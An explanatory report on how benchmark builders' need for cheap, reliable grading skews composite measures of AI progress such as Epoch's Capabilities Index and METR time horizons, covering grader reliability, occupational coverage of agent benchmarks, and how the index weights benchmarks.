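# How the need for gradable answers biases composite measures of AI progress

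## Benchmarks, graders and composite indices

Composite measures of AI progress combine the results of many tests, called benchmarks, into one number per model or one curve across years of models. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset is a collection of problems, such as school mathematics questions or bug reports from software projects. The metric turns successes and failures on individual problems into one score, most often the percentage solved.

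Any such score requires a grader, a program or person that decides whether an answer is good. Graders vary enormously in price, and benchmark builders have good reason to prefer cheap ones. If AI systems are better at cheaply graded tasks than at other work, or improve faster at them, a curve built from benchmarks will misstate the progress of AI as a whole.

### Ways of grading an answer

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts graders into programs, language models and people. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers in unexpected forms. Language models can handle open-ended work, but they cost more than programs, may give a different verdict on a second run, and need checking against human graders. People set the standard for the other two but are slow and expensive. The table lists the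 methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A program compares the final answer with a stored one | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | A program runs the submitted code and checks what it does | Misses whatever nobody wrote a test for |
| Rubric with a language-model judge | A model checks the work against a list of written criteria | Experts must first write the criteria |
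| Comparison with a language-model judge | A model reads two outputs and picks the better one | Yields a ranking, with no fixed pass mark |
| Rubric or comparison with human graders | People do the same job as the model judge | Slow, and graders differ |
| Expert verdict | A specialist decides whether the whole piece of work is acceptable | Highest cost per answer, and experts differ |

Answer keys and unit tests are forms of automatic scoring, and the remaining methods are forms of judged scoring. Gradability is how easily and reliably someone can score an answer to a task, ideally with a program.

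A reliable grader gives the same answer the same mark twice, and its marks match what a competent person would think of the work. Programs are very repeatable. Scoring by judgment is noticeably less so, even when experts do it. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, pairs of experts marked the same model answers on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models, o4 Mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts slightly better (0.603 and 0.605). For comparisons of two outputs, *MindTailor* (2026) uses as its reference point a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that two people gave the same verdict about 63% of the time when ties counted as a possible verdict and 81% when they did not.

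Experts disagree even more when they grade whole pieces of work. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks from blind reviewers differed by 23.9 raw points on average. The average mark across all the reviewers was much steadier, with a reliability coefficient of 0.84 out of a possible 1. A benchmark builder can therefore get more reliable marks by hiring several experts for each answer, but this multiplies the cost of what was already the most expensive method.

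Language-model judges can grade some work that has no single correct answer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a figure of over 80% agreement between strong judges and human preferences on general chat. It also reports from earlier work that judges are influenced by the order in which two answers appear, favour text they wrote themselves, and can give highly repeatable scores that correlate only weakly with those of a human panel. Subjective criteria are harder for them. The best judge in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) came within the range of human disagreement on task quality but stayed well outside it on two subjective rubrics. *BenGER* tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human marker by comparing its marks with those of a single expert. The model passed on solutions written by people but failed completely on solutions written by language models, which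 are what a benchmark needs a judge to grade.

### One coding fix, graded twice

Anthropic's guide describes a task in which an AI agent must repair a login system that lets users in when the password field is empty. Two tests grade the repair by checking that the system refuses an empty password and a null value (a marker for missing data). Once the tests exist, a program can run them on every new model at almost no cost.

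A person who maintains the software would also want to know whether the same repair closes the hole, but she would have other concerns. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, compared the two kinds of grading in its *Research Update* (2025). The reviewers also looked for thin test coverage, missing documentation, formatting errors and other faults of code quality. If an agent closed the hole by pasting the same check into five files, both tests would pass, but the maintainer would send the work back.

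SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems drawn from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, and its grader runs each project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers would reject fixes that pass those tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing where they came from. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

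That adjustment was large. METR had also mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted at the time, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. One expert's judgment covers more of what matters than the tests do, but it is clearly not a fixed, correct answer.

### From single benchmarks to long curves

A single benchmark, however well graded, is a useful measure only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results and studies trends in AI, points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a far worse one when both score 0%, or a very good model from an even better one when both score 100%. The benchmark separates models only while their scores are in between, and models now pass through that range quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. Scores on SWE-bench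 Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year, according to Anthropic's guide.

A composite index gives each model one number, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. The simplest kind is a weighted average. When the maintainers of such an index replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the old and new averages measure different things, so they don't belong on the same curve unless someone runs the old models on the new benchmark.

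Stitching deals with this by using models that were run on both benchmarks. Suppose an early model solves 40% of an easy benchmark and a later model solves 90% of it. The later model solves only 10% of a harder benchmark, while a recent model solves 60%. The early and recent models were never run on the same benchmark, but the later model's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is. With enough overlaps, a statistical procedure can place all the models and benchmarks on a single scale, producing a stitched series. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the statistics to educational testing, where examiners had to compare students who had sat different exams.

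The procedure makes the strong assumption that one number per model is enough. Epoch compares that number to a chess player's Elo rating and acknowledges that the assumption is over-simplified.

### Three measures and their users

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's own stitched series, currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Those values are arbitrary, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

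METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Human working time puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, as overlapping models do in the ECI. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

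The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, produced by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average with nine components in version 5.0.1. The company replaces components as models master them. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because it considered the test saturated.

The three are less independent than they look, since METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks inside the ECI.

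People use these numbers in different ways, most often to compare models. In August 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" because it had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind two models many times its size. Companies also compare models this way. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI and has added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

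In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says the index is mainly meant to show long-term trends and possible changes in the pace of progress. In simulations with artificial data, Epoch could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, which would matter if AI systems began to speed up AI research. Epoch has also compared models' scores with the computing power that went into them, and estimates that the computing power needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

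Forecasters draw the most far-reaching conclusions from time horizons. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interprets METR's updated figures as growth of about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. It argues that the current rate suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, but predicts that the rate will fall back. When METR published its 2025 comparison of tests and reviewers, a reader in the discussion *METR Research Update* called time horizons "fairly load-bearing in timelines discourse". Another agreed that the comparison weakened forecasts based on time horizons, but still considered time horizons the best single piece of evidence available.

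### What the curve leaves out

Selection bias is the error that arises when the way cases enter a sample is related to the quantity being measured. Suppose a city wants to know how fast its traffic moves. Its buses already carry satellite trackers, so each year it publishes their average speed as the speed of traffic. But buses keep to the main roads. If main roads are always five kilometres an hour faster than side streets, the published figure is too high every year, but the change from one year to the next is correct. If the city then spends its whole repair budget on bus routes, the main roads speed up and the side streets do not, so the trend is wrong too. Putting trackers on more buses would not correct either error.

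Raji and colleagues describe the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks as "samples of convenience", which developers assemble from whatever is easily available to them. Gradability selection is one form of this. Tasks that a program can score are overrepresented among the benchmarks that people build, and then among those that enter the trend datasets. METR says that it chooses tasks with success criteria that a program can check, and it warns that most jobs do not consist of such tasks.

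Measuring how much a sample leaves out requires a list of everything it should have covered. For paid work, the closest thing to such a list is O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and activities each involves. Artificial Analysis already uses an O*NET-style taxonomy to weight its separate indices for fields such as law and healthcare.

The curve's level is wrong if skill at hard-to-grade work is behind or ahead of skill at checkable work by a constant gap. Its slope is wrong if one of the two is improving faster. If a single underlying ability drives both, which is an assumption behind the ECI's single score per model, then the checkable tasks are a fair gauge of the rest and selecting them introduces little bias.

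Which error matters depends on how the measure is used. A constant gap would mislead an employer who takes an eight-hour time horizon to mean that she can hand over a day's work, but it would not change the date of an acceleration. An error in slope makes forecasts less accurate, and the inaccuracy grows with every year of extrapolation.

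## Why checkable tasks become benchmarks

Selection begins when a benchmark's builders choose which tasks to include, long before anyone computes an index. Many kinds of work drop out at this point for practical reasons, because a usable task needs a clear statement, an answer that competent people agree on, a cheap, consistent grader, and a record of how well people do the same task.

### What a task needs

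In one office, a payroll clerk works out the month's pay for 40 employees from their time sheets. Her manager tries to steady a team that has just lost its most popular member.

The clerk's task is easy to state, and a benchmark builder can put everything she needs (time sheets, pay rates and tax rules) in one folder. The manager relies on things that nobody has written down, such as who in the team trusts whom. Much of the manager's skill is also in working out what the problem is, so a builder who writes the problem down has already done that part of the job.

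Payroll also has a right answer, but two good managers might handle the unhappy team differently, and a third might disapprove of both. People who judge work in law, design and business strategy disagree in the same way, as the 23.9-point gap between markers in *BenGER* showed.

Measuring a long trend requires grading every answer from every model, so grading time adds up. Suppose an expert takes half an hour to mark one answer. A benchmark of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would then take 250 hours per model. Marking all 264 models in the ECI would take 66,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. A program could mark the payroll totals for all of them in minutes.

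Even with more money, the manager's task would still be hard to grade, because nobody would know for months whether the team had recovered, and every model would need its own team to manage. Benchmarks that need a cheap grader therefore exclude work whose results arrive late, work that depends on how other people react, and most physical work.

Finally, benchmark builders need human results to interpret a score. A model that gets 70% of payroll runs right could be impressive or useless, depending on how often clerks get them right. A builder can give the same time sheets to ten clerks, but the cost rises with the length of the task. If a task takes a skilled person three weeks, testing ten people costs 30 weeks' wages. This pushes builders towards tasks that last minutes or hours. METR cannot place a task on its time-horizon scale without an estimate of how long people take to do it.

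### The old recipe and its replacements

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham describes the kind of benchmark that meets all these requirements. These familiar benchmarks had text-only tasks that experts could do within several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and the experts did better than the AI systems. His main example is GPQA, the science test that Artificial Analysis dropped from its index in September. It stayed useful for a remarkably long time, but by May Burnham considered it clearly saturated, along with many similar benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding.

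The recipe is failing because models have caught up with experts on short written problems that have checkable answers. Burnham advises benchmark builders to give up at least one of the four elements. He thinks that giving up any of them leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks, but takes more time and money than the old recipe did.

Benchmark builders can use pictures instead of text. Burnham and his colleagues laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked them to name the step in which each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while a few informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

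A benchmark builder who gives up short tasks can use long runs of card games, or software projects that would take people weeks. Burnham suggests asking for a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that works as well as commonly used ones.

Benchmarks can test beyond what experts know by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematical problems of this kind for which a program can check a proposed solution. Optimisation problems work similarly, since a score can keep rising after it passes the best human result.

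All three choices let the builder keep a cheap grader. The next generation of benchmarks could therefore be longer, more visual and harder than anything people can do, and still leave out the manager's work. Replacing saturated benchmarks weakens the selection for gradable tasks only if builders accept answers that are hard to grade. Burnham also recommends this. He says nearly everyone in benchmarking knows that useful work seldom has short right-or-wrong answers, but that the field has been slow to act on it.

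Burnham's best example of a hard-to-grade benchmark is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. The competition had refined its marking over decades, so the AI companies did not have to invent a grading system. He would like to see AI systems compete in the same way for best-paper awards, law review publication and short-story prizes.

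Using contest judges to grade models saves money, but it suits a single comparison better than tracking progress over many years. Contests set new problems each time, and their judges are unlikely to go back and grade models from 2023. Unless old and new models are graded on the same problems, researchers can't combine the results into one trend.

### Which work the benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured which kinds of work end up in benchmarks. They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps in an environment such as a web browser. Each benchmark had to include some tasks that resemble real work, and together they contain 72,342 tasks.

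The researchers then built two classifications from O*NET. One sorts work by domain, from 23 job families such as management or legal work down to occupations and individual tasks. The other sorts it by skill, from four broad groups down to 41 activities such as "Getting Information" or "Working with Computers". They used the language model GPT-5 to match each benchmark task to every domain and skill in these lists that the task involved.

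Because processing every task would have been expensive, Wang and colleagues drew tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five until further batches added almost nothing new. This left 10,288 tasks. WebShop, which has 12,251 shopping tasks, and GAIA, which has 466, each contributed 300. The results therefore reflect the variety of benchmarks more than the number of tasks in them.

GPT-5 matched 91.2% of the tasks to a valid entry in the domain list and 95.5% to one in the skill list. Wang and colleagues give two accounts of the human checks of these matches, which may refer to separate exercises. In one, two people examined 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the other, three graduate students examined 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with 92% and 93% of the model's choices.

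The students were judging choices GPT-5 had already made. They might have agreed less often if they had started with a blank form, but probably not by enough to change the overall picture. Most disagreements concerned vaguely worded tasks. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or programming.

Tasks from all 43 benchmarks together covered 13 of the 23 job families in the domain classification (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills in the skill classification (85.4%). A family apparently counts as covered if at least one task falls into it, yet ten families have none. Skill coverage is higher because one task can draw on several general skills. The broadest single benchmark was GDPval, which OpenAI designed to represent knowledge work across many fields. Its 220 tasks covered 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills, while SWE-bench covered 13.0% and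 17.1%.

The tasks are concentrated in the computer and mathematical family. It has 8,622 of the 19,179 examples that Wang and colleagues counted, or 45%, according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, which reproduces the study's chart. (The total is larger than the 10,288 tasks because a task can belong to several families.) They put the same family at 7.6% of employment.

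The 7.6% figure needs some caution because the chart gives this family 5.2 million workers, which is 7.6% of only about 68 million, less than half of all American jobs. The percentage may refer only to digital work, since the researchers also estimated how much of each occupation's work is digital. As a share of all jobs, the figure would be smaller and the mismatch greater.

Tests for software agents can be expected to include little physical work, so the fairest comparison is with other work that people do on computers. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each O*NET task as digital or physical.

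| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The figure for management may be too low. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a newsletter summary of the study, reports 676 management examples, which would be 3.5% of the total. By either figure, management has very few examples for a field with 11 million workers.

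The examples are spread just as unevenly across skills. "Working with Computers" has 6,840 examples, although Wang and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 2.4% of employment when skills are weighted by their importance in each job. "Guiding and Motivating Subordinates", the skill the manager was using with her unhappy team, has none.

The examples that do match a profession often cover only part of its work. Many benchmarks simplify real tasks by leaving out context or steps, and 27.0% of the examples need only one skill.

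Wang and colleagues looked only at benchmarks for agents, and they point out that older question-and-answer tests cover some of the missing domains. Hudson (2026) included those tests in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, which assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 O*NET activities for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He found benchmarks for 24 activities and none for the other 17, which are physical or managerial.

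Hudson's total is lower than the 35 that Wang and colleagues found, partly because he classified whole benchmarks by what they mainly measure, whereas GPT-5 listed every skill a task touched. One person also made all of Hudson's assignments. Even so, in both counts benchmarks are plentiful for handling information and very scarce for managing people.

### Is gradability the cause?

Wang and colleagues blame the skew on "methodological convenience", meaning that builders prefer domains where instructions are easy to write and a program can easily verify success. This explanation fits the requirements that a benchmark task has to meet and may well be right, but their study does not test it. They compared the distribution of benchmarks with employment and wages without measuring how easily the work in each job family could be graded, so they could not check whether more gradable work gets more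 benchmarks.

The expertise of the people who build AI benchmarks could also explain much of this pattern. Most of them are computer scientists, who can judge code themselves. A programmer can write 50 coding problems in a week without help, but to write 50 problems in tax law she would have to find and pay a tax lawyer. Benchmarks would then cluster around programming even if tax questions were just as easy to mark.

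The availability of data may matter as much as expertise in determining which tasks become benchmarks. Programmers publish much of their work, including bug reports, repairs and the tests that check the repairs, whereas companies rarely publish personnel files or board papers. SWE-bench drew its problems from public programming projects. Benchmark builders also tend to use data that already exists. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite a finding that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

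A review of about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 concludes that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures shape benchmarks. It supports the idea that several causes are involved, but it doesn't estimate how much each one contributes.

Commercial demand may also explain software's large share of benchmark examples. The Decoder reports an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly half of the actions that AI agents took through the company's public interface. That is close to software's share of benchmark examples, as one would expect if benchmark builders test what customers buy. But checkability could also influence demand. Customers may use agents for programming because models are good at it, and models may be good at it partly because companies train them on tasks that a program can check.

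Existing figures allow a rough test, because some work is easy to check but far from the researchers' own trade. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had language models score 17,951 O*NET tasks for how feasible it would be to train an AI system on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. The score averages eight features of a task, including how far a program could verify the result, whether a computer can cheaply simulate the setting, and how quickly feedback arrives. Tasks that require a physical body score zero.

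On their scale from 0 to 100, computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, and office and administrative occupations are second at 53.2. Payroll clerks score 75.16. Yet office work has only 3,186 benchmark examples for 18.2 million workers, or about 175 per million, while computer and mathematical work has about 1,660 per million, more than nine times as many. Ease of checking alone doesn't explain this difference. Expertise, public data or demand probably accounts for much of it.

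The comparison between office work and management, however, fits the idea that gradability matters. Computer scientists are outsiders to both, and companies keep most of the documents from both private, yet office work has roughly three to seven times as many examples per worker as management, depending on which count of management examples is right. On Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, chief executives score low despite their high general exposure to language models. The two researchers attribute this to subjective standards of success and settings that are hard to simulate.

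Neither comparison is strong evidence. Tomei and Klein Teeselink studied what AI systems could learn, not what people could grade, and an average of eight features is a loose substitute for gradability. The scores also came from language models, which may reflect the research community's habits, including its idea of which tasks suit a benchmark.

A better study would work with individual O*NET tasks and leave out the physical ones. For each task *i*, researchers would count the matching benchmark examples, *n*, and fit a model such as:

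log E[*n*ᵢ] = *a* + *b*₁*G*ᵢ + *b*₂*R*ᵢ + *b*₃*D*ᵢ + *b*₄*C*ᵢ

Here E[*n*ᵢ] is the expected number of examples. *G* is the task's gradability, *R* is how close the task is to the researchers' own work, *D* is the amount of public data about it, and *C* is the commercial demand for automating it. The coefficient *b*₁ gives the effect of gradability among tasks alike in the other three respects. If *b*₁ were near zero, Wang and colleagues' explanation would be wrong. Anyone estimating it would have to measure demand in the years before the benchmarks appeared, because the benchmarks themselves might have created later demand.

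The four causes are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. Programming is high on all four, and public code often comes with its own tests, so more public data also means easier grading. Even among the eight features that Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored, a single underlying factor accounts for 69.0% of the variation. A study to separate the causes would need many cases like payroll, where they don't occur together.

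Comparing tasks within programming would also help. Programmers fix bugs and design systems that others can maintain for ten years, and they do both for the same customers, but a program can reliably check only the bug fixes. If benchmarks overwhelmingly favour bug fixes, expertise and demand can't be the reason.

No published study appears to have made this comparison, although much of the material exists. Wang and colleagues have mapped the benchmark tasks to O*NET, and Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published gradability scores for each O*NET task. The comparison would still need measures of expertise, data and demand, and preferably a human check of those scores.

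Some builders now start from a list of occupations and then look for ways to grade the work. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues worked with more than 250 industry experts to write over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, defined with reference to O*NET and the federal classification of occupations. On the hardest tier, AI systems fully pass an average of 2.6% of tasks. How quickly such projects spread may also help show what holds them back. If it is the cost of grading, they should become much more common as language-model judges improve. If it is mainly that computer scientists know little about other people's jobs, cheaper judges will make less difference, because each new benchmark will still need its own few hundred experts.

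## How trend datasets admit and weight benchmarks

A benchmark changes a long-run curve only if someone adds its results to the dataset behind the curve. Suppose a researcher writes 200 problems about managing difficult teams, pays experienced managers to judge the answers, and publishes scores for ten models. Epoch AI might still leave her benchmark out of the ECI. Even if Epoch included it, the index might hardly change, because the ECI weights some benchmarks several times as heavily as others.

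### Entry rules

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It also added older benchmarks, most of them long saturated, because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise.

Epoch admits only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it left out WebDev Arena. WebDev Arena has people choose between two web applications built by different models, then converts their votes into Elo ratings. These ratings can rise without limit, so none corresponds to full marks. Epoch's current statistical method depends on the 0-to-1 rule because it models scores with a distribution defined only in that range.

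The rule doesn't mention graders, but it is harder for judged work to meet. An answer key always produces a percentage. People who compare two pieces of work produce wins and losses, which become a comparable percentage only if every model faces the same opponent. GDPval meets this condition. Epoch AI explains that an expert sees a model's document or spreadsheet beside one by a human professional, without knowing which is which, and ranks them. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. This works, but somebody has to commission the human professional's version of every task. (An index can also convert Elo ratings to its own scale, at the price of further assumptions.)

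The preference for widely used benchmarks probably also favours benchmarks with cheap graders, since AI companies and researchers can run them more often. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which set out the original method behind the ECI, checked 41 benchmarks and found that 26 had appeared in public results from eight leading AI companies. The other 15 included DeepResearch Bench, which tests long research reports, and a creative-writing benchmark that uses rubric scores.

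Ho and colleagues also require the benchmarks that Epoch runs itself to be easy to run. When a benchmark offers several metrics, they generally use the one most like an accuracy out of 100%, so for DeepResearch Bench they recorded citation accuracy. A research report can cite every source correctly and still be badly argued, so a benchmark of open-ended work can be included in the dataset with a metric that misses much of what made it open-ended.

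The last rule is that a model needs at least four benchmark scores to get an ECI value. Under its current methodology, Epoch AI counts only scores between 0.1 and 0.9 towards the four, although a model that qualifies keeps all its scores. A new model with 95% on a dozen old tests and 40% on three hard ones would have qualified under the older wording, but now needs another score in that range. The quickest way to get one is to run a benchmark that a program can grade.

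Expensive grading also means fewer scores. The 2025 dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some benchmarks had more than 40 scores, while the management researcher has only ten. Ho and colleagues say the main practical constraint on their method is the need for enough data, with enough models in common between benchmarks.

Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for lucky guesses and known errors. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 0.5. The first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had errors in 43% of its problems, so Epoch treats 57% as the maximum. Work graded by judgment seldom has a known maximum. METR's maintainers approved 68% of human-written fixes, which gives a rough ceiling for that kind of grading, but few benchmarks include such a check.

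### The graders behind the 59 benchmarks

Epoch AI's list of benchmarks has grown from 38 in the 2025 paper to 41 in an earlier version of the *Overview* and 59 now. Epoch doesn't sort them by grader. The table sorts them approximately, leaving nine of the newer benchmarks unassigned because their grading is harder to establish.

| Grader | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 30 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, MMLU |
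| Program that runs the work or checks its result | 13 | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, METR Time Horizons |
| Judgment by people or a language model | 7 | GDPval, Remote Labor Index, Lech Mazur Writing |
| Unassigned | 9 | DTBench, LMCA, ProofBench |

Some cases are borderline. Humanity's Last Exam uses a language model to decide whether a short answer matches the stored one, which is much closer to using an answer key than to judging quality. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench as a test of learning from experience in a complex board game. EBR-bench is in the second row because a game's rules can determine the score.

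Judged benchmarks make up about 12% to 27% of the list, depending on how many of the unassigned benchmarks are judged, so most of the list is scored automatically. The judged share has risen since the 2025 paper, where the creative-writing benchmark was the only one whose listed metric was a rubric score. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, have since been added.

The 14 benchmarks with scores reported by developers are all older tests with answer keys, such as GSM8K for school mathematics and TriviaQA for general knowledge. They help place the early models, so the first part of the curve depends almost entirely on answer keys. Work graded by judges mainly affects the most recent part.

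### From benchmark scores to one number

Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark, μ, depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

μ = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch reports as its ECI value, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The benchmark slope α determines how quickly the expected score changes as capability rises above or falls below difficulty.

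Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

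Real scores miss these predictions. The current method gives each benchmark its own noise, σ_b, which is the typical size of the miss when the expected score is 50%. (It has nothing to do with the function σ, despite the shared letter.) The standard deviation at any other expected score is:

standard deviation = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

If σ_b is 0.1, scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when it is 50%, 6 points when it is 90%, and 2 points when it is 99%. The differences shrink near 0% and 100% because scores can't go past those limits.

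Epoch uses a Bayesian method to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels at the same time, which produces a range of plausible values for each. The estimates use only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no margin of error because they fix the scale, and every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them.

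Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing work by the statistician who leads the index, gives 4 November 2026 as the date of the report on the switch to this method. The version in the 2025 paper used the same S-curve but chose the values that minimized the total squared difference between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. It had no noise term for each benchmark, and it fixed the scale with a benchmark instead of two models, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

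### Hidden weights

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index by hand and publishes them. The ECI has no such list, and Epoch AI says only that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. The approximation below, which is not Epoch's own, uses the formula to estimate what this means.

Take a benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise as known, and consider how precisely one score on it pins down a model's capability. If *C* rises by one point, the expected score rises by about αμ(1 − μ), which is the steepness of the S-curve at that place. The noise has a variance of 4σ_b²μ(1 − μ). Statisticians measure the information in a score by squaring the first quantity and dividing it by the second:

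information ≈ [αμ(1 − μ)]² / [4σ_b²μ(1 − μ)] = α²μ(1 − μ) / (4σ_b²)

When the fit combines several scores into one estimate of *C*, it weights each score roughly in proportion to the information it provides about *C*. Benchmarks with steeper slopes and less noise therefore get more weight, and each benchmark counts most for models that score around 50% on it.

Epoch's published slopes for ARC-AGI (0.21) and WeirdML (0.08) show how unequal the weights can be. If the two benchmarks have equal noise and a model's expected score on each is 50%, ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML, since (0.21/0.08)² ≈ 7. If σ_b is 0.1 for both, a single ARC-AGI score determines the model's ECI to within about 2 points, and a single WeirdML score to within about 5.

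Ho and colleagues explain that a benchmark's slope depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep whether or not the tasks are important. A realistic sample of someone's job would include both five-minute emails and month-long projects, so its slope would be shallow and each score would count for less.

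The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a trade-off, since a shallow benchmark is informative about a much wider range of models. It also calculates the margin of error by dividing noise by the steepness of the curve. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, a score of 50% would put a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The post assumes that noise is constant along the curve, but notes that this is wrong near the ends. Under Epoch's formula, where noise shrinks there, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7.

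The least-squares version weighted scores differently because it had no noise term. Each score's weight was roughly proportional to [αμ(1 − μ)]² alone. The table compares the two methods' weights, scaled so that a steep benchmark at an expected score of 50% has a weight of 1.

| Benchmark and expected score | Weight under the current method | Weight under least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.21, score 50% | 1 | 1 |
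| Slope 0.08, score 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Slope 0.21, score 50%, twice the noise | 0.25 | 1 |
| Slope 0.21, score 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The third row matters most for judged work. Least squares gave a noisy benchmark as much influence as a precise one, whereas the current method cuts a benchmark's weight to a quarter when its noise doubles. This is good statistical practice, but a benchmark with unreliable judges can therefore be on Epoch's list and have very little effect.

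The effect of unreliable judges on a benchmark's weight depends on the kind of errors they make. Suppose the managers who mark the 200 leadership problems pass or fail get one verdict in ten wrong at random. A hopeless model would score 10% and a perfect one 90%, so the curve would be about a fifth flatter in the middle and the benchmark would lose roughly a third of its weight. The random errors would add little noise because they would largely average out over 200 problems. But if a different panel marked each model, and some panels were stricter than others, the differences would not average out. Scores would scatter widely around the prediction and σ_b would rise.

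σ_b also rises for reasons unrelated to grading, because it covers every reason why scores depart from the prediction, including a benchmark testing a different skill from the others. If the management benchmark had perfect judges, but skill at management only loosely followed skill at programming and mathematics, its scores would be far from what *C* predicts. The fit would then raise σ_b and probably flatten the slope. Other things being equal, a benchmark counts less the more it measures something the rest of the list misses.

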